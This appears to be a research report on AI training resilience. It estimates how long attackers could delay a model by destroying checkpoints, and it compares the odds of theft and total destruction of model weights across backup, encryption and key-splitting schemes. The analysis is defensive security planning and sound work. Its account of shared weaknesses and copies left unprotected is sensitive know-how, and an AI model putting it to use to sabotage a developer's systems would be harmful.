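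Meta responded by dividing the GPUs into 10 to 20 groups that each hold the whole model. When a machine fails, its group drops out and restarts while the others keep training, then copies the latest state from a healthy group. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall per failure from 10 minutes to three, which Meta calculates would raise effective training time to 80%. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also finds, in a simulation, that restarts can take up most of the running time above 100,000 GPUs. To reduce this loss, it proposes having groups of machines duplicate one another's work, which takes two to three times the normal amount of computing.

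### From accidents to attacks

All these stops came from accidents or planned work. Some of what the records show also applies to sabotage, most clearly when the attacker can crash only a few machines at a time.

Such an attacker would add to the stops that engineers already handle several times a day. Each stop on Meta's 32,000-GPU job wasted five to eight minutes, so an attacker would have to cause 18 to 29 stops a day, on top of the usual nine, to waste another tenth of the run's time. Engineers might blame bad hardware at first, since RSC-1's failure rate rose sevenfold without an attack. But a 10% loss would delay a two-month run by only about a week.

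An attacker gains only a little more by choosing when to stop the run, since timing can at most double the average progress lost per stop. On the Solar Open cluster, it would have raised the average loss from about one hour to a little over two. The difference hardly matters for a run that saves every few minutes.

The inference does not hold when many machines fail together. ByteDance keeps a pool of spare machines ready to join a job, and sets the pool's size by assuming that machines fail independently. Wan, Liu and colleagues justify this by observing that large jobs usually lose one machine at a time and very rarely several at once. They use each machine's daily failure rate to calculate how many could fail in a day, and keep enough spares to cover 99% of days. For a cluster of 1,200 machines with Meta's rate of 2.3 failures per 1,000 machines per day, the rule gives seven spares.

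An attack that disabled a hundred of those machines would use up the spares at once. The owner might still continue training more slowly, since engineers can rearrange a checkpoint to fit fewer machines. A project without software to do this would have to wait for repairs. On the Solar Open cluster, a job needed 60 of the 63 servers, and automatic restarts failed for hours when fewer were available.

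Meta's system of groups also depends on some groups staying healthy. If an attacker stopped all of them, the job would have to restart from remote storage. Meta measured 10 minutes for an ordinary restart on about 100,000 GPUs, which is the closest of these figures to the time needed to restart a whole cluster. That figure applies only when the machines work, their software is trusted and the storage is intact. After an attack, the restart would take at least that long and probably far longer.

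Attackers can also target recovery systems, and several of the worst delays on record began with accidental faults there. Two of Solar Open's automatic recoveries took 9.65 and 3.25 hours because nobody had renewed the GPU licences after a hardware replacement, so the repaired servers could not rejoin the pool. On one of Meta's research clusters, a job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times. Each restart took machines from less urgent jobs, causing 548 interruptions in all. ByteDance's platform recorded 1,104 errors in the file system that stores checkpoints and data.

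The Solar Open team also found that starting a job on 60 servers took more than eight hours, although tests on two to four servers had shown no problem. The servers were all reading small pieces of data at once, which overwhelmed the part of the storage system that keeps track of files. Five organisations had to compare their monitoring data to find the cause, after which startup took less than eight minutes. An owner who moved a run to unfamiliar machines after an attack could have to solve similar problems before training resumed.

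Engineers can recover quickly from accidents partly because they don't need to know what went wrong before restarting. ByteRobust removes every suspect machine and restarts the job on the rest. In one case it removed six machines, and several days of background tests later showed that two of them had defective processors. This works because a hardware fault in one machine doesn't spread to others. An intruder may have access to machines that pass every test, so the owner may have to investigate before restarting. Even the multi-day searches for silent hardware faults are an imperfect guide to how long that investigation would take, because the engineers trusted their tools and most of their machines.

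Frequent accidents give a project practice at recovery, which helps against sabotage. Meta restarted Llama's pre-training 466 times in 54 days, so its engineers knew that their checkpoints would load and had software to load them. However, a normal restart uses the newest checkpoint in the cluster's own storage. A destructive attack may leave only off-site copies or month-old checkpoints, and normal restarts don't test whether the off-site copies are complete or the old checkpoints still work with the current code.

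These records are also too short to show that losing every checkpoint is rare. They cover about 2.6 years of cluster operation in total. If no cluster lost all its checkpoints in that time, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that such accidents happen less than about once a year per cluster. Even a much longer record would not give the rate of attacks, which depends on whether a particular state wants to stop a particular project.

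## How much training time can an attacker erase by destroying saved copies?

In the published failure records, engineers could generally restart from a recent checkpoint. An intruder who interrupts training and also deletes the recent checkpoints forces them to restart from an older copy or from the beginning. The delay then depends on how old the newest surviving copy is and how soon the owner has trusted machines running again.

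### A formula for the delay

The delay is the sum of two parts:

D = R + A/k

Here *D* is the time from the stop until the run is back at the point it had reached, and *R* is the restore time. *A* is the age of the newest clean copy when the run stopped, meaning one the attacker has neither destroyed nor altered. *A* counts only training time, so days when the machines were idle add nothing. The factor *k* is the speed of the repeated work relative to the original, so it is 1 on the same machines and 2 if the repeat runs twice as fast.

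Suppose the newest clean copy is 12 hours old, restoring it takes three days, and the lost training is repeated at its original speed. The delay is then three and a half days. Repeating the training twice as fast would save six hours.

If the owner makes copies at regular intervals, *A* averages half the interval plus the time a copy takes to reach its destination. Epoch AI's model of ordinary crashes uses the same half-interval average. After unnoticed tampering, *A* extends back to the last copy made before the tampering began.

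### Five cases for a 90-day run

Ninety days is a plausible length for a large run. Llama 3.1 405B took 54 days, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took between 90 and 165. The table shows how the delay varies with which saved copies survive, assuming an attack is equally likely on any day of the run. The cases are illustrative and leave out the time needed to send each copy to its destination.

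| What survives | Average age of the newest clean copy | Greatest age | Speed of the repeat | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster storage with frequent saves | Minutes to 2 hours | Minutes to a few hours | 1 | R + minutes to 2 hours |
| A remote copy made daily | 12 hours | 1 day | 1 | R + 12 hours |
| An offline copy made weekly | 3.5 days | 7 days | 1 | R + 3.5 days |
| No copy of this run | 45 days | 90 days | 1 | R + 45 days |
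| No copy, but twice the computing power | 45 days | 90 days | 2 | R + 22.5 days |

If an attack leaves cluster storage intact, the loss depends on the checkpoint interval, which can change during a run. Lablup found that the interval in the Solar Open run was usually 2.2 hours. It grew to 3.3 hours when the team moved to longer texts, because each step took longer, and the team later cut it to 1.4 hours. An attack at a random moment would therefore have erased between about 40 minutes and 1.7 hours of work on average, depending on the phase of the run.

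Daily remote copies limit the loss to about a day of training. A weekly offline copy, kept on media with no network connection, limits it to about a week. If someone misses a week, the loss can reach two weeks.

Storage use on the Solar Open cluster grew by about 510 TB in 55 days, mostly because checkpoint files accumulated. Eight weekly offline copies of about 1.3 TB each would have taken up about 10 TB, or 2% of that growth.

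If no copy survives, the owner has to restart training from the beginning. An attacker who knew the schedule would strike near the end of the run, when almost 90 days of work could be lost. But copies of the weights left over from evaluations probably accumulate during a run, and even one recent copy would save most of the progress.

As training runs get longer, the gap grows between the time lost when one saved copy is destroyed and the time lost when all of them are. Epoch AI found that training time for leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029, and argues that longer runs would not make economic sense. Losing every copy of a nine-month run would erase four and a half months of work on average, while a surviving daily copy would limit the average loss to half a day.

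How much the worst case matters depends on its probability. Let *q* be the chance that an attack which destroys the cluster's storage also reaches every other copy. With daily remote copies and a 90-day run, the average amount of work to repeat, in days, is

0.5(1 − q) + 45q

With daily copies, the two terms are equal when *q* is about 1.1%. With weekly copies, the first term is 3.5(1 − *q*), and the two are equal when *q* is about 7%. An owner who already copies daily and estimates the risk of losing everything at more than 1% would therefore usually gain more from adding a copy that the same intruder can't reach than from copying more often.

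The restore time can easily exceed the time spent repeating lost training. Assuming *R* is two weeks in every case, the average delay would be 14.5 days with a daily copy, 17.5 days with a weekly one and 59 days with none. But *R* could differ between the cases, because an intruder who deleted remote copies probably had wide access to the company's systems, and the owner would have more machines and accounts to check before trusting them again.

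### Repeating the work faster or slower

Twice as many GPUs usually give a little less than twice the speed, because the GPUs spend more time communicating. When the Solar Open engineers went from 16 servers to 60, throughput fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second, presumably per GPU. At that rate, 3.75 times as many servers would have trained only 2.9 times as fast. The engineers recovered the lost speed after retuning the software several times.

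A large company could probably find the extra chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 GPUs in December 2025, and that research and development took about half of its computing that year. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. Doubling the chips for a run of that size would have taken between 5% and 11% of OpenAI's research capacity at the end of 2025. Newer runs may be larger and need a bigger share. A small project such as Solar Open, whose training job used 60 of its 63 servers, could not double its chips without renting machines elsewhere.

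Using more chips to repeat lost training faster takes them away from other work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes Anthropic as telling investors that customer demand exceeds its available computing power. A company in that position has to turn away customers or postpone experiments to speed up the repeat.

Some of the extra speed may come from ordinary growth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, or grew about 1.4-fold every 90 days if the rate was steady. A company growing that fast could repeat a 90-day run in about 64 days with the same share of its chips, if the software scaled well.

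The attack may also leave the owner with fewer machines, so that *k* falls below 1. The delay to the finish can then be much longer than *D*, because the rest of the run is slow too. If the speed *k* lasts until the end, and *W* is the training that still remained when the attack came, measured at the original speed, the finish slips by

F = R + A/k + W(1/k − 1)

If an attack on day 45 of the 90-day run destroys half the machines but misses a 12-hour-old remote copy, repeating the lost half-day takes a full day, and the remaining 45 days of training take 90. The run finishes 46 days late, plus the restore time. The destroyed machines cause far more of this delay than the deleted checkpoints, which set training back by only 12 hours of work.

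The formula also shows how much time extra machines can recover. If the attack on day 45 destroyed every copy but the owner restarted and ran at twice the speed throughout, repeating the whole run would take 45 days, and it would finish late only by the restore time. Without the attack, the owner could have used those extra chips to finish early, so the attack would still have delayed the run.

### Why the loss has a ceiling

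An attacker who destroys all of a training run's checkpoints can at most force the owner to restart from the first step and repeat the computing done before the attack. The engineers still have the code, the data, the chips and their earlier models, and they remember which settings worked. A second run on the same data should give a model of similar quality, so they don't need to reproduce the lost weights exactly.

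A repeated training run may take less work than the original, because it could start with the upgrades and settings changes that the engineers had to make partway through the first run.

In the worst case, losing every copy of GPT-4.5 on the last day of training would have cost OpenAI about $430 million in repeated computing. This estimate uses the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for the run (70,000 GPUs and 127.5 days) and Epoch's typical price of $2 per GPU-hour. Repeating the run on more GPUs would shorten the delay but not reduce the cost, because the run would still need at least as many GPU-hours.

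The restore time has no such ceiling, and the ceiling on repeated computing holds only if the owner still has what a new run needs. Four kinds of loss would raise it:

- **Datasets.** Developers can collect public text again, but they would have to filter it again too, and some of it may no longer be available. They also train on text written by models, which takes computing power to regenerate, and on examples written or rated by people, which takes months of work.
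- **Training environments.** In reinforcement learning, a common method of post-training, a model attempts tasks and the software rewards it for good results. The environments are the tasks and the programs that score them, and people have to build and test many of them.
- **Code.** Without the training software, the engineers could not restart at all until they had rewritten it.
- **Experiment records.** Small test runs show which model designs and settings work. If the results disappear, the team may have to run some of the tests again.

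Code and records take up little space, so copying them costs almost nothing. Datasets are larger. At 4 bytes per token, Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion training tokens would fill about 62 TB, roughly as much as thirteen of its full checkpoints. A rerun could replace lost checkpoints only if the code, records and datasets survive, so an owner who copies only the checkpoints off site leaves what a rerun needs unprotected.

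### How much of a project sits in the final run?

If an attacker destroyed the experiment records too, the maximum loss would depend on how much the company had spent on experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated this amount for three companies by comparing each company's spending on R&D computing with the cost of the runs that produced its released models.

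| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs | R&D computing per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.4 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.1 |

The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the computing each model needed, assuming GPU prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The OpenAI figures are weaker because they come from press reports on documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last months of the year. Epoch AI also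 had to guess over how many years the company spread its research costs.

The shares are uncertain in other ways. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, whose training cost Denain and Wu could estimate only very roughly. The shares are also based on spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic, because GPUs tend to do less useful arithmetic per hour in experiments, where jobs fail and wait more often.

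An attacker who erased every checkpoint from OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 would have destroyed the results of about a tenth of that year's spending on R&D computing. Most of the rest paid for knowledge about what works, which would survive in the company's records and its staff's memory. Denain and Wu argue that a competitor who learns what works from the leading companies could replicate their results for a fraction of the cost. If so, the victim of an attack should be able to rebuild its own results even more easily, because its staff ran the experiments.

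The paper's evidence for that argument is thin. Companies that learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and the paper describes the three data points as inconclusive.

If an attacker destroyed the code, data and records along with the checkpoints, and the company had to repeat every experiment, the table implies a ceiling 4 to 10 times as high. That is a loose upper limit, because nobody would repeat the experiments that failed and the staff would remember the main results of the others.

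GPT-4.5's training run used about 10% or less of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024, but it lasted 90 to 165 days. Losing every copy near the end could have delayed the model by several months. Most of the company's research would have continued while it repeated the run, unless the attack also disabled the machines used for experiments.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. That is more than the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI, relying on press reports, gives for Anthropic's R&D computing in all of 2025. But the 2026 estimate combines final runs with experiments and internal use, so it can't show whether final runs still take about a tenth of such spending.

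### Post-training on a finished base model

Once pre-training is complete and its result is safe, an attacker can erase only the post-training done so far. Sun and colleagues say this stage uses hundreds of GPUs for days or weeks. If three weeks of post-training follow a 90-day pre-training run, destroying all the post-training checkpoints at a random moment in those three weeks erases 10.5 days of work on average. The lost work is also easier to redo quickly than lost pre-training, because a company that had thousands of GPUs for pre-training can more easily double the number on a job that uses hundreds.

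Post-training is not always short. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's first reasoning models, including o1 and o3-mini, took 1% to 30% as much computation as their base models. For a 90-day base run, that would be one to 27 days on the same machines at the same efficiency. However, reinforcement learning uses GPUs less efficiently because the model spends much of the time generating attempts at its tasks. Denain and Wu assume that GPUs reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, the 27 days would become 54. An appendix to their article assumes only 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning, and that midpoint would give more than 100 days. Epoch AI's percentages describe models from 2024 and early 2025, so they may be too low for current ones.

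A long post-training stage needs the same protection as pre-training, including remote copies of its own checkpoints. It also depends more than pre-training does on environments and human feedback, so an attacker who destroyed those could delay it by more than the time needed to redo the lost computing.

A company's newest model doesn't always depend on its largest training run. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5, although each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Epoch AI expects the growth to resume, but a company can evidently improve its models without risking a longer run each time.

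A finished base model is also easier to preserve than a run in progress, because post-training needs only its weights. If an attacker destroyed the base files, engineers could continue from a model derived from them, such as the version customers use. To make the owner repeat all of pre-training, the attacker would have to destroy the base model and every usable model derived from it.

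## Why is destroying every copy of the weights harder than stealing one?

Destroying a model's weights is harder than stealing them because a saboteur has to destroy every copy from which the work could continue, while a thief needs only one. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney write that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, but they doubt that sabotage would stop an American project, because the developer could move its training elsewhere and rebuild its data centres.

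Their doubt about sabotage is based on buildings and computing power. How hard it is to erase the saved files depends on how many copies exist and how much they have in common.

### One copy or all of them

Suppose a developer keeps *n* copies of a model's weights in different places, and an attacker has the same chance *p* of getting into each place. Suppose too that getting into one place makes it no easier to get into another. The thief fails only if every attempt fails, while the saboteur succeeds only if every attempt succeeds:

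chance of stealing at least one copy = 1 − (1 − p)^n

chance of destroying every copy = p^n

With a single copy, an attacker is as likely to destroy every copy as to steal one. With five copies and an independent 30% chance of success against each, the attacker has an 83% chance of stealing at least one and a 0.24% chance of destroying all five. A sixth copy would raise the chance of theft to 88% and cut the chance of total destruction to 0.07%.

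Time also helps a thief more than a saboteur, because an owner who notices that a copy is gone can replace it from the others, but can't undo a theft. Suppose an attacker has an independent 5% chance each month of reaching each of five copies. Over a year, the chance of stealing at least one is about 95%. If the owner checks the copies every month and replaces any that are missing, the attacker has to destroy all five in the same month, and the chance of that happening during the year is about 1 in 270,000. If nobody checks, lost copies are never replaced, and the chance that all five are gone by the end of the year is about 2%.

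These values of *p* are illustrative. An intelligence service is much more likely to succeed than a criminal gang, and some copies are easier to reach than others. The formulas also assume that the copies are independent and that a break-in gives the attacker the same chance of taking a file as of deleting it, but neither assumption holds in most real systems.

### When one weakness reaches every copy

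Libraries and archives have studied this problem for longer than AI companies, because they try to keep files for decades. Baker, Shah and colleagues (2006), in *A fresh look at the reliability of long-term digital storage*, argue that designers often assume that copies fail independently when in fact they share causes of failure. Their examples fit an AI developer well:

- **Administrators.** In most systems an administrator can delete or alter data without restriction. If one team runs all the copies, one mistake can damage all of them.
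- **Keys.** If the owner encrypts every copy with the same key, losing the key makes every copy useless.
- **Outside services.** Copies that all need the same licence server stop working when that server disappears.
- **Location.** The attacks of September 2001 destroyed a data centre in New York. Its backup across the river took over correctly, but staff could not get there through the chaos in the streets, and it eventually stopped for lack of attention.

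An intruder who takes over the right account can exploit the first of these on purpose. This is a common-cause loss, the loss of several copies through one shared weakness. If *c* is the chance that an attacker finds such a weakness, then

chance of destroying every copy = c + (1 − c) × p^n

The table uses a *p* of 0.3 throughout.

| Copies | Theft of at least one | Destruction of all, no shared weakness | Destruction of all, *c* = 1% | Destruction of all, *c* = 5% |
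|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 31% | 34% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% | 9.9% | 14% |
| 3 | 66% | 2.7% | 3.7% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.24% | 1.2% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.0006% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

A 5% chance of a shared weakness makes losing all five copies about 20 times as likely, and doubling the number of copies to ten barely helps. Reducing that chance from 5% to 1% would cut the risk of losing them all by three-quarters without adding any copies.

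A 5% chance of losing every copy also adds substantially to the training that would have to be repeated. For the 90-day run with daily remote copies, the average would be about 2.7 days of repeated work, of which 2.25 would come from the rare cases in which no copy survives.

Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for accidents. In their model, α is 1 when failures are independent and smaller when one failure makes the next more likely. If *V* is the average time before a copy fails and *U* is the time needed to repair it, each extra copy multiplies the expected time to total loss by α*V*/*U*. For the disks in their example, this multiplier is 4.2 million when failures are independent, but only about 10 at the lowest α they consider reasonable. Their formula describes faults that arrive one after another, so the formula with *c* better describes an intruder who deletes everything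 in one night.

### Losses that nobody has noticed

Copies matter only if they would load on the day of the attack. Baker and colleagues distinguish faults that an owner sees at once, such as a dead disk, from faults that stay hidden until someone tries to read the file. An accidental deletion, a missing encryption key or a successful attack can stay hidden until then.

In one worked example, two disks hold the same data. Each disk fails once in 1.4 million hours on average, and its owner restores it within 20 minutes. Hidden damage is five times as common as disk failure. If nobody checks for it, the pair loses data after 32 years on average, which gives a 79% chance of loss within 50 years. Checking each disk three times a year raises the average to about 6,100 years and cuts the chance to 0.8%. Even with those checks, the chance rises to 7.8% if a first fault makes a second one ten times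 as likely.

A training run lasts months rather than decades, so a backup job that stopped working three weeks ago is a more realistic worry than decaying disks. An owner can guard against both by regularly reading each copy and comparing its checksum, a short number computed from the whole file that changes if any part of the file changes. A checksum can reveal damage to an encrypted file without the key, but it can't show that the key still works, so the owner also needs to restore a copy from time to time and resume training from it for a few steps.

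LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe") is a preservation system built around such checks. Baker and colleagues, some of whom worked on it, describe it as many loosely connected copies on cheap machines, which must check one another often because readers open most archived files too rarely to notice damage. It also avoids depending on outside services such as the internet's address lookup system. They warn that checking and repair add risks, because an attacker can use the messages that copies exchange during a check, and repair software under an attacker's control could spread damage to sound copies.

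### Where the copies of a model sit

The American research institute RAND (2024) lists five settings in which a developer has to protect a model's weights: training, research, internal use, online service to customers, and machines that another organisation runs on its own premises. Backups and published models add two more. The copies differ in what an owner could do with them after an attack.

| Where the copy sits | What it usually holds | What the owner could do with it |
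|---|---|---|
| Training storage | Full checkpoints | Resume the run exactly |
| Remote or offline backup | Full checkpoints, if the owner includes the optimizer state | Resume the run exactly |
| Research and evaluation machines | Weights, often from an earlier step | Start a new phase of training from them |
| Inference servers, which answer users' requests, at the developer or a cloud partner | Weights of finished models, often rounded | Run the model, or train further from a less precise start |
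| Customers' own machines | Encrypted weights of finished models | Run the model while the key service works |
| Public downloads of open-weight models | Weights | Run the model or train it further |

Only the first three rows apply to a model still in training, so the fewest copies exist before the run finishes, which is also when losing them would cause the longest delay. After release, the count can rise quickly. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 850,000 H100 GPUs for purposes other than research at the end of 2025. If a tenth of them ran one model, and each instance needed 72 GPUs, about 1,200 instances would have held the weights in memory.

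The same deployment software would usually install all 1,200 of those copies, so an intruder who controlled it could remove them all. Copies on customers' premises can also share a weakness. NVIDIA describes a design that lets a developer place a model on machines it doesn't own without exposing the weights. The model arrives encrypted, and a key-release service provides the key only after checking that the hardware and software are genuine. If that service stops for good and nobody has another copy of the key, no customer can start the model again.

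Developers of closed models rarely say how many copies they hold or where. They have good reason not to, because such a list would help both thieves and saboteurs. RAND advises companies to keep the details of how they protect their weights secret. ByteDance's figure of nearly 35,000 checkpoint loads in six months is a count of uses, not copies. A developer may not even know its own total. RAND notes that researchers sometimes copy weights to another server for convenience, and that a company's network may contain several untracked copies.

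The number of copies of a published model is unknown because anyone may have downloaded the files. A leak has a similar effect. Citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The owner could download the weights again after a public leak, but not if a foreign intelligence service kept the stolen copy to itself.

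### Why protection against theft favours fewer copies

In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels for AI companies, each matched to a more capable class of attacker. The work covers only the theft, copying and imitation of weights. RAND acknowledged that protecting a model's integrity and availability also matters, but left both out of scope. It focused on weights because they contain the results of expensive computing, data and research, and a thief needs little more than the computing power to run them.

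| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Rules that affect copies |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers; controls on extra copies; every key in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few centrally managed locations; at most 20 people able to make copies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Copies only in physically separate systems, with a hardware limit on outgoing data |
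| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Copies only in an isolated network or special hardware; no way to recover a lost key |

RAND gives three main reasons for keeping copies of the weights in only a few places. First, many controls, such as logging and monitoring, work only if the company knows where its weights are. Second, protecting most copies well doesn't prevent theft if a thief can take one that is badly protected. Third, a company facing insiders or attackers who exploit unknown software flaws must expect some defences to fail, so it should leave as few points to attack as possible.

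This advice still allows several copies. At SL3 the company may keep separate copies for training, research and production, and at SL4 it may have several protected systems, each with its own copy. Any further copy at SL3 needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. A backup could get that approval, but none of the levels requires a backup, and RAND's "backup and recovery tools" measure is for removing compromised devices and accounts.

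The SL5 rules would make recovery harder still. RAND suggests keeping the weights of models in use inside tamper-resistant devices that can run or fine-tune a model but can't output its weights. A company that lost every other copy could go on serving customers from such a device, but it might not be able to transfer the model to its training cluster. RAND leaves open whether the devices should be able to copy weights to one another. Under its rules, if someone loses a password or security key, the data it protects are lost permanently. RAND also ranks the security of the weights well above keeping the system running. These are sensible choices against theft, but they leave a saboteur little to destroy, since destroying the key has the same effect as destroying the files.

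Some experts RAND interviewed said that a company could not secure its weights unless it cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. RAND also wrote that no company could reach SL5 at the time.

RAND's later work keeps the same emphasis. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the security levels to techniques and design knowledge. It contrasts weights, which a company can centralise, with insights, which are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. This spread makes insights hard to keep secret, but it would also make them hard for an attacker to erase. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites for running trained models, and its summary gives confidentiality and integrity as the aims but does not mention availability.

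*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists availability as an objective alongside confidentiality and integrity. It notes that hostile states may want to stop a rival from automating AI research as well as to acquire its models. The document is a first draft of detailed requirements for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies and security specialists.

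The draft's main rules still concern theft. They require the weights to be kept in "weight enclaves", isolated systems that run only approved code, each within a single building. A developer may have several enclaves, but a connection between them can carry only a limited amount of data, and anything larger has to travel on encrypted physical media. The rules allow a second copy in another city but make it slower and more laborious to keep up to date.

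### Copying out takes time, deleting takes permission

The formulas so far use the same *p* for both attacks, but theft and deletion face different obstacles. A thief has to move the files, which would take about 11 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B's 810 GB of weights over a 10-gigabit connection. One safeguard RAND suggests at SL3 would let researchers run any code on a server that can send out only 400 KB an hour. At that rate, moving the same files would take about 230 years, or about 58 years if each weight were rounded to 4 bits.

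At SL4, the limit on outgoing data applies to the whole system that holds the weights, and RAND suggests a total of about 5% of their size per year. Stealing a full copy at that rate would take about 20 years, but RAND recommends a large safety margin because a thief might need only a rounded version or a quarter of the weights. If a tenth of the full size were enough, the theft would take about two years. The experts also disagreed about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

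Limits on data leaving the protected system don't slow a saboteur, because a command to delete a file travels into the system and is tiny however large the file is. The defense against deletion is permissions, the rules that determine which accounts may change or remove which files.

A company that limits outgoing data could make stealing one copy of the weights harder than destroying every copy. Suppose the limits reduce the chance of theft from each copy to 2%, while the chance of deleting each copy stays at 30%. With one copy, theft has a 2% chance and total destruction a 30% chance. With two copies, the chances are 4% and 9%. Only with a third copy does destruction become less likely than theft, with chances of 5.9% for theft and 2.7% for destruction.

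By the same numbers, spare copies are more attractive for a well-protected company than for a careless one, provided that each new copy gets the same controls. If each copy has a 30% chance of being stolen, going from two copies to three raises the risk that at least one is stolen by about 15 percentage points. If the chance is 2%, the third copy raises that risk by only about 2 points and lowers the risk of total destruction by more than 6 points.

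### Putting a copy beyond one intruder's reach

Adding copies helps most when each one would require a different kind of break-in. The general formula multiplies the chances of destroying each copy, which need not be equal. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of destroying the copy in training storage, a 10% chance of destroying a remote copy that another team controls, and a 2% chance of destroying a copy on a drive in a locked vault. The chance of destroying all three is 0.1%, less than half the chance of destroying five identical copies that each have a 30% chance of being destroyed.

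An offline copy is the simplest way to add that difference. A full checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B takes up 4.9 TB and fits on one large drive, which an intruder on the network can't reach once somebody unplugs it. The draft from Thiergart and colleagues already requires encrypted physical media for large transfers, so a company following it would have the equipment and procedures for offline backups. The draft also mentions, as a speculative idea, sites that train a model together and synchronise their gradients once a day by carrying such media between them. Weekly backups would be much less work for the staff than that.

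Baker and colleagues describe several weaknesses of offline copies. Fetching, loading and returning the medium costs money and leads to handling mistakes, and reading can wear out a tape. Insiders can still reach the copies, and damage stays hidden for longer because people check them less often. In one example, a large IT company closed a research laboratory and had its projects copied to tape. By the time other researchers wanted the data, nobody could tell which tape held what, and there was too much to index again. A drive holding a checkpoint from a training run could be almost as unhelpful without the matching code, settings and data position.

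An immutable copy stays connected, but the storage system blocks any change or deletion before a set date. An intruder who has taken over an ordinary administrator's account can't destroy it, and software can check and restore it without anyone handling a drive. Destroying the disks or losing the encryption key still makes the copy unrecoverable, and the protection fails if someone can shorten the waiting period. An immutable copy also conflicts with RAND's approach of removing surplus copies, because the company can't delete it and has to guard it until the date passes.

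RAND recommends a similar protection for records of who accessed the weights. At SL2 the company stores these logs in a system that accepts new entries but no edits. At SL4 it sends them through a data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction, to a separate isolated network. The same arrangement could hold checkpoints. The training cluster could send files in but get nothing back, so an intruder on the cluster could not copy the archive out through the diode. The archive's software would also have to accept new files without overwriting old ones. To restore a checkpoint, staff would have to carry a copy out of the archive, which could take hours or days.

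Giving the copies separate administrators reduces the risk from stolen accounts and dishonest staff. Baker and colleagues praise the British Library's digital archive, where no single administrator can affect more than one copy. They think this works better than requiring two people to approve each dangerous action, because in a crisis both may approve a mistake based on the same false belief. RAND and the SL5 draft still rely on approval by two or more people for sensitive operations.

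Two-person approval is a good defence against one corrupt employee or one stolen account, which is the main concern in theft. But an intruder who controls the approval software might not need either person. Separate teams with separate systems avoid this weakness, but they increase the number of staff who can reach the weights, which conflicts with RAND's limit of 20 people who can make copies. An owner could stay within the limit by giving the second team only encrypted files and keeping the key elsewhere.

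### Splitting the key

Encryption lets an owner store copies with people it doesn't fully trust, but losing the key would make all of those copies unusable. Giving several people the whole key makes it less likely to be lost but easier to steal. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method, which divides a key into *n* shares so that any *k* of them can recover it and fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it.

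The simplest case needs two shares. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each custodian holds a different point elsewhere on the line. Lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height, so one custodian alone learns nothing about the key. Two custodians can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key. A parabola requires three points, and higher-degree curves require more. Real systems use the same method with whole numbers, keeping only the remainders after division by a large prime.

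When any *k* of *n* shares suffice, a thief must obtain *k* of them, and a saboteur must destroy *n* − *k* + 1 to leave too few. With five shares, of which any three suffice, both need three. If an attacker has a 30% chance of reaching each custodian, theft and destruction each have a 16% chance of success. Adding custodians lowers both risks as long as the chance of reaching each one is below a half. With nine shares, of which any five suffice, both risks fall to about 10%.

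The files still need protection, because a thief needs an encrypted copy as well as the key, and a saboteur can destroy either all the files or enough of the key shares that the key can't be rebuilt. The table assumes that there are five copies of the files, that an attacker has a 30% chance of reaching each copy and each key holder, and that every attempt is independent.

| How the owner protects five copies | Theft of usable weights | Loss of every usable copy |
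|---|---|---|
| No encryption | 83% | 0.24% |
| One key with one holder | 25% | 30% |
| A different key for each copy, each with its own holder | 38% | 3.5% |
| One key, any 2 of 5 shares | 39% | 3.3% |
| One key, any 3 of 5 shares | 14% | 17% |
| One key, any 4 of 5 shares | 2.6% | 47% |

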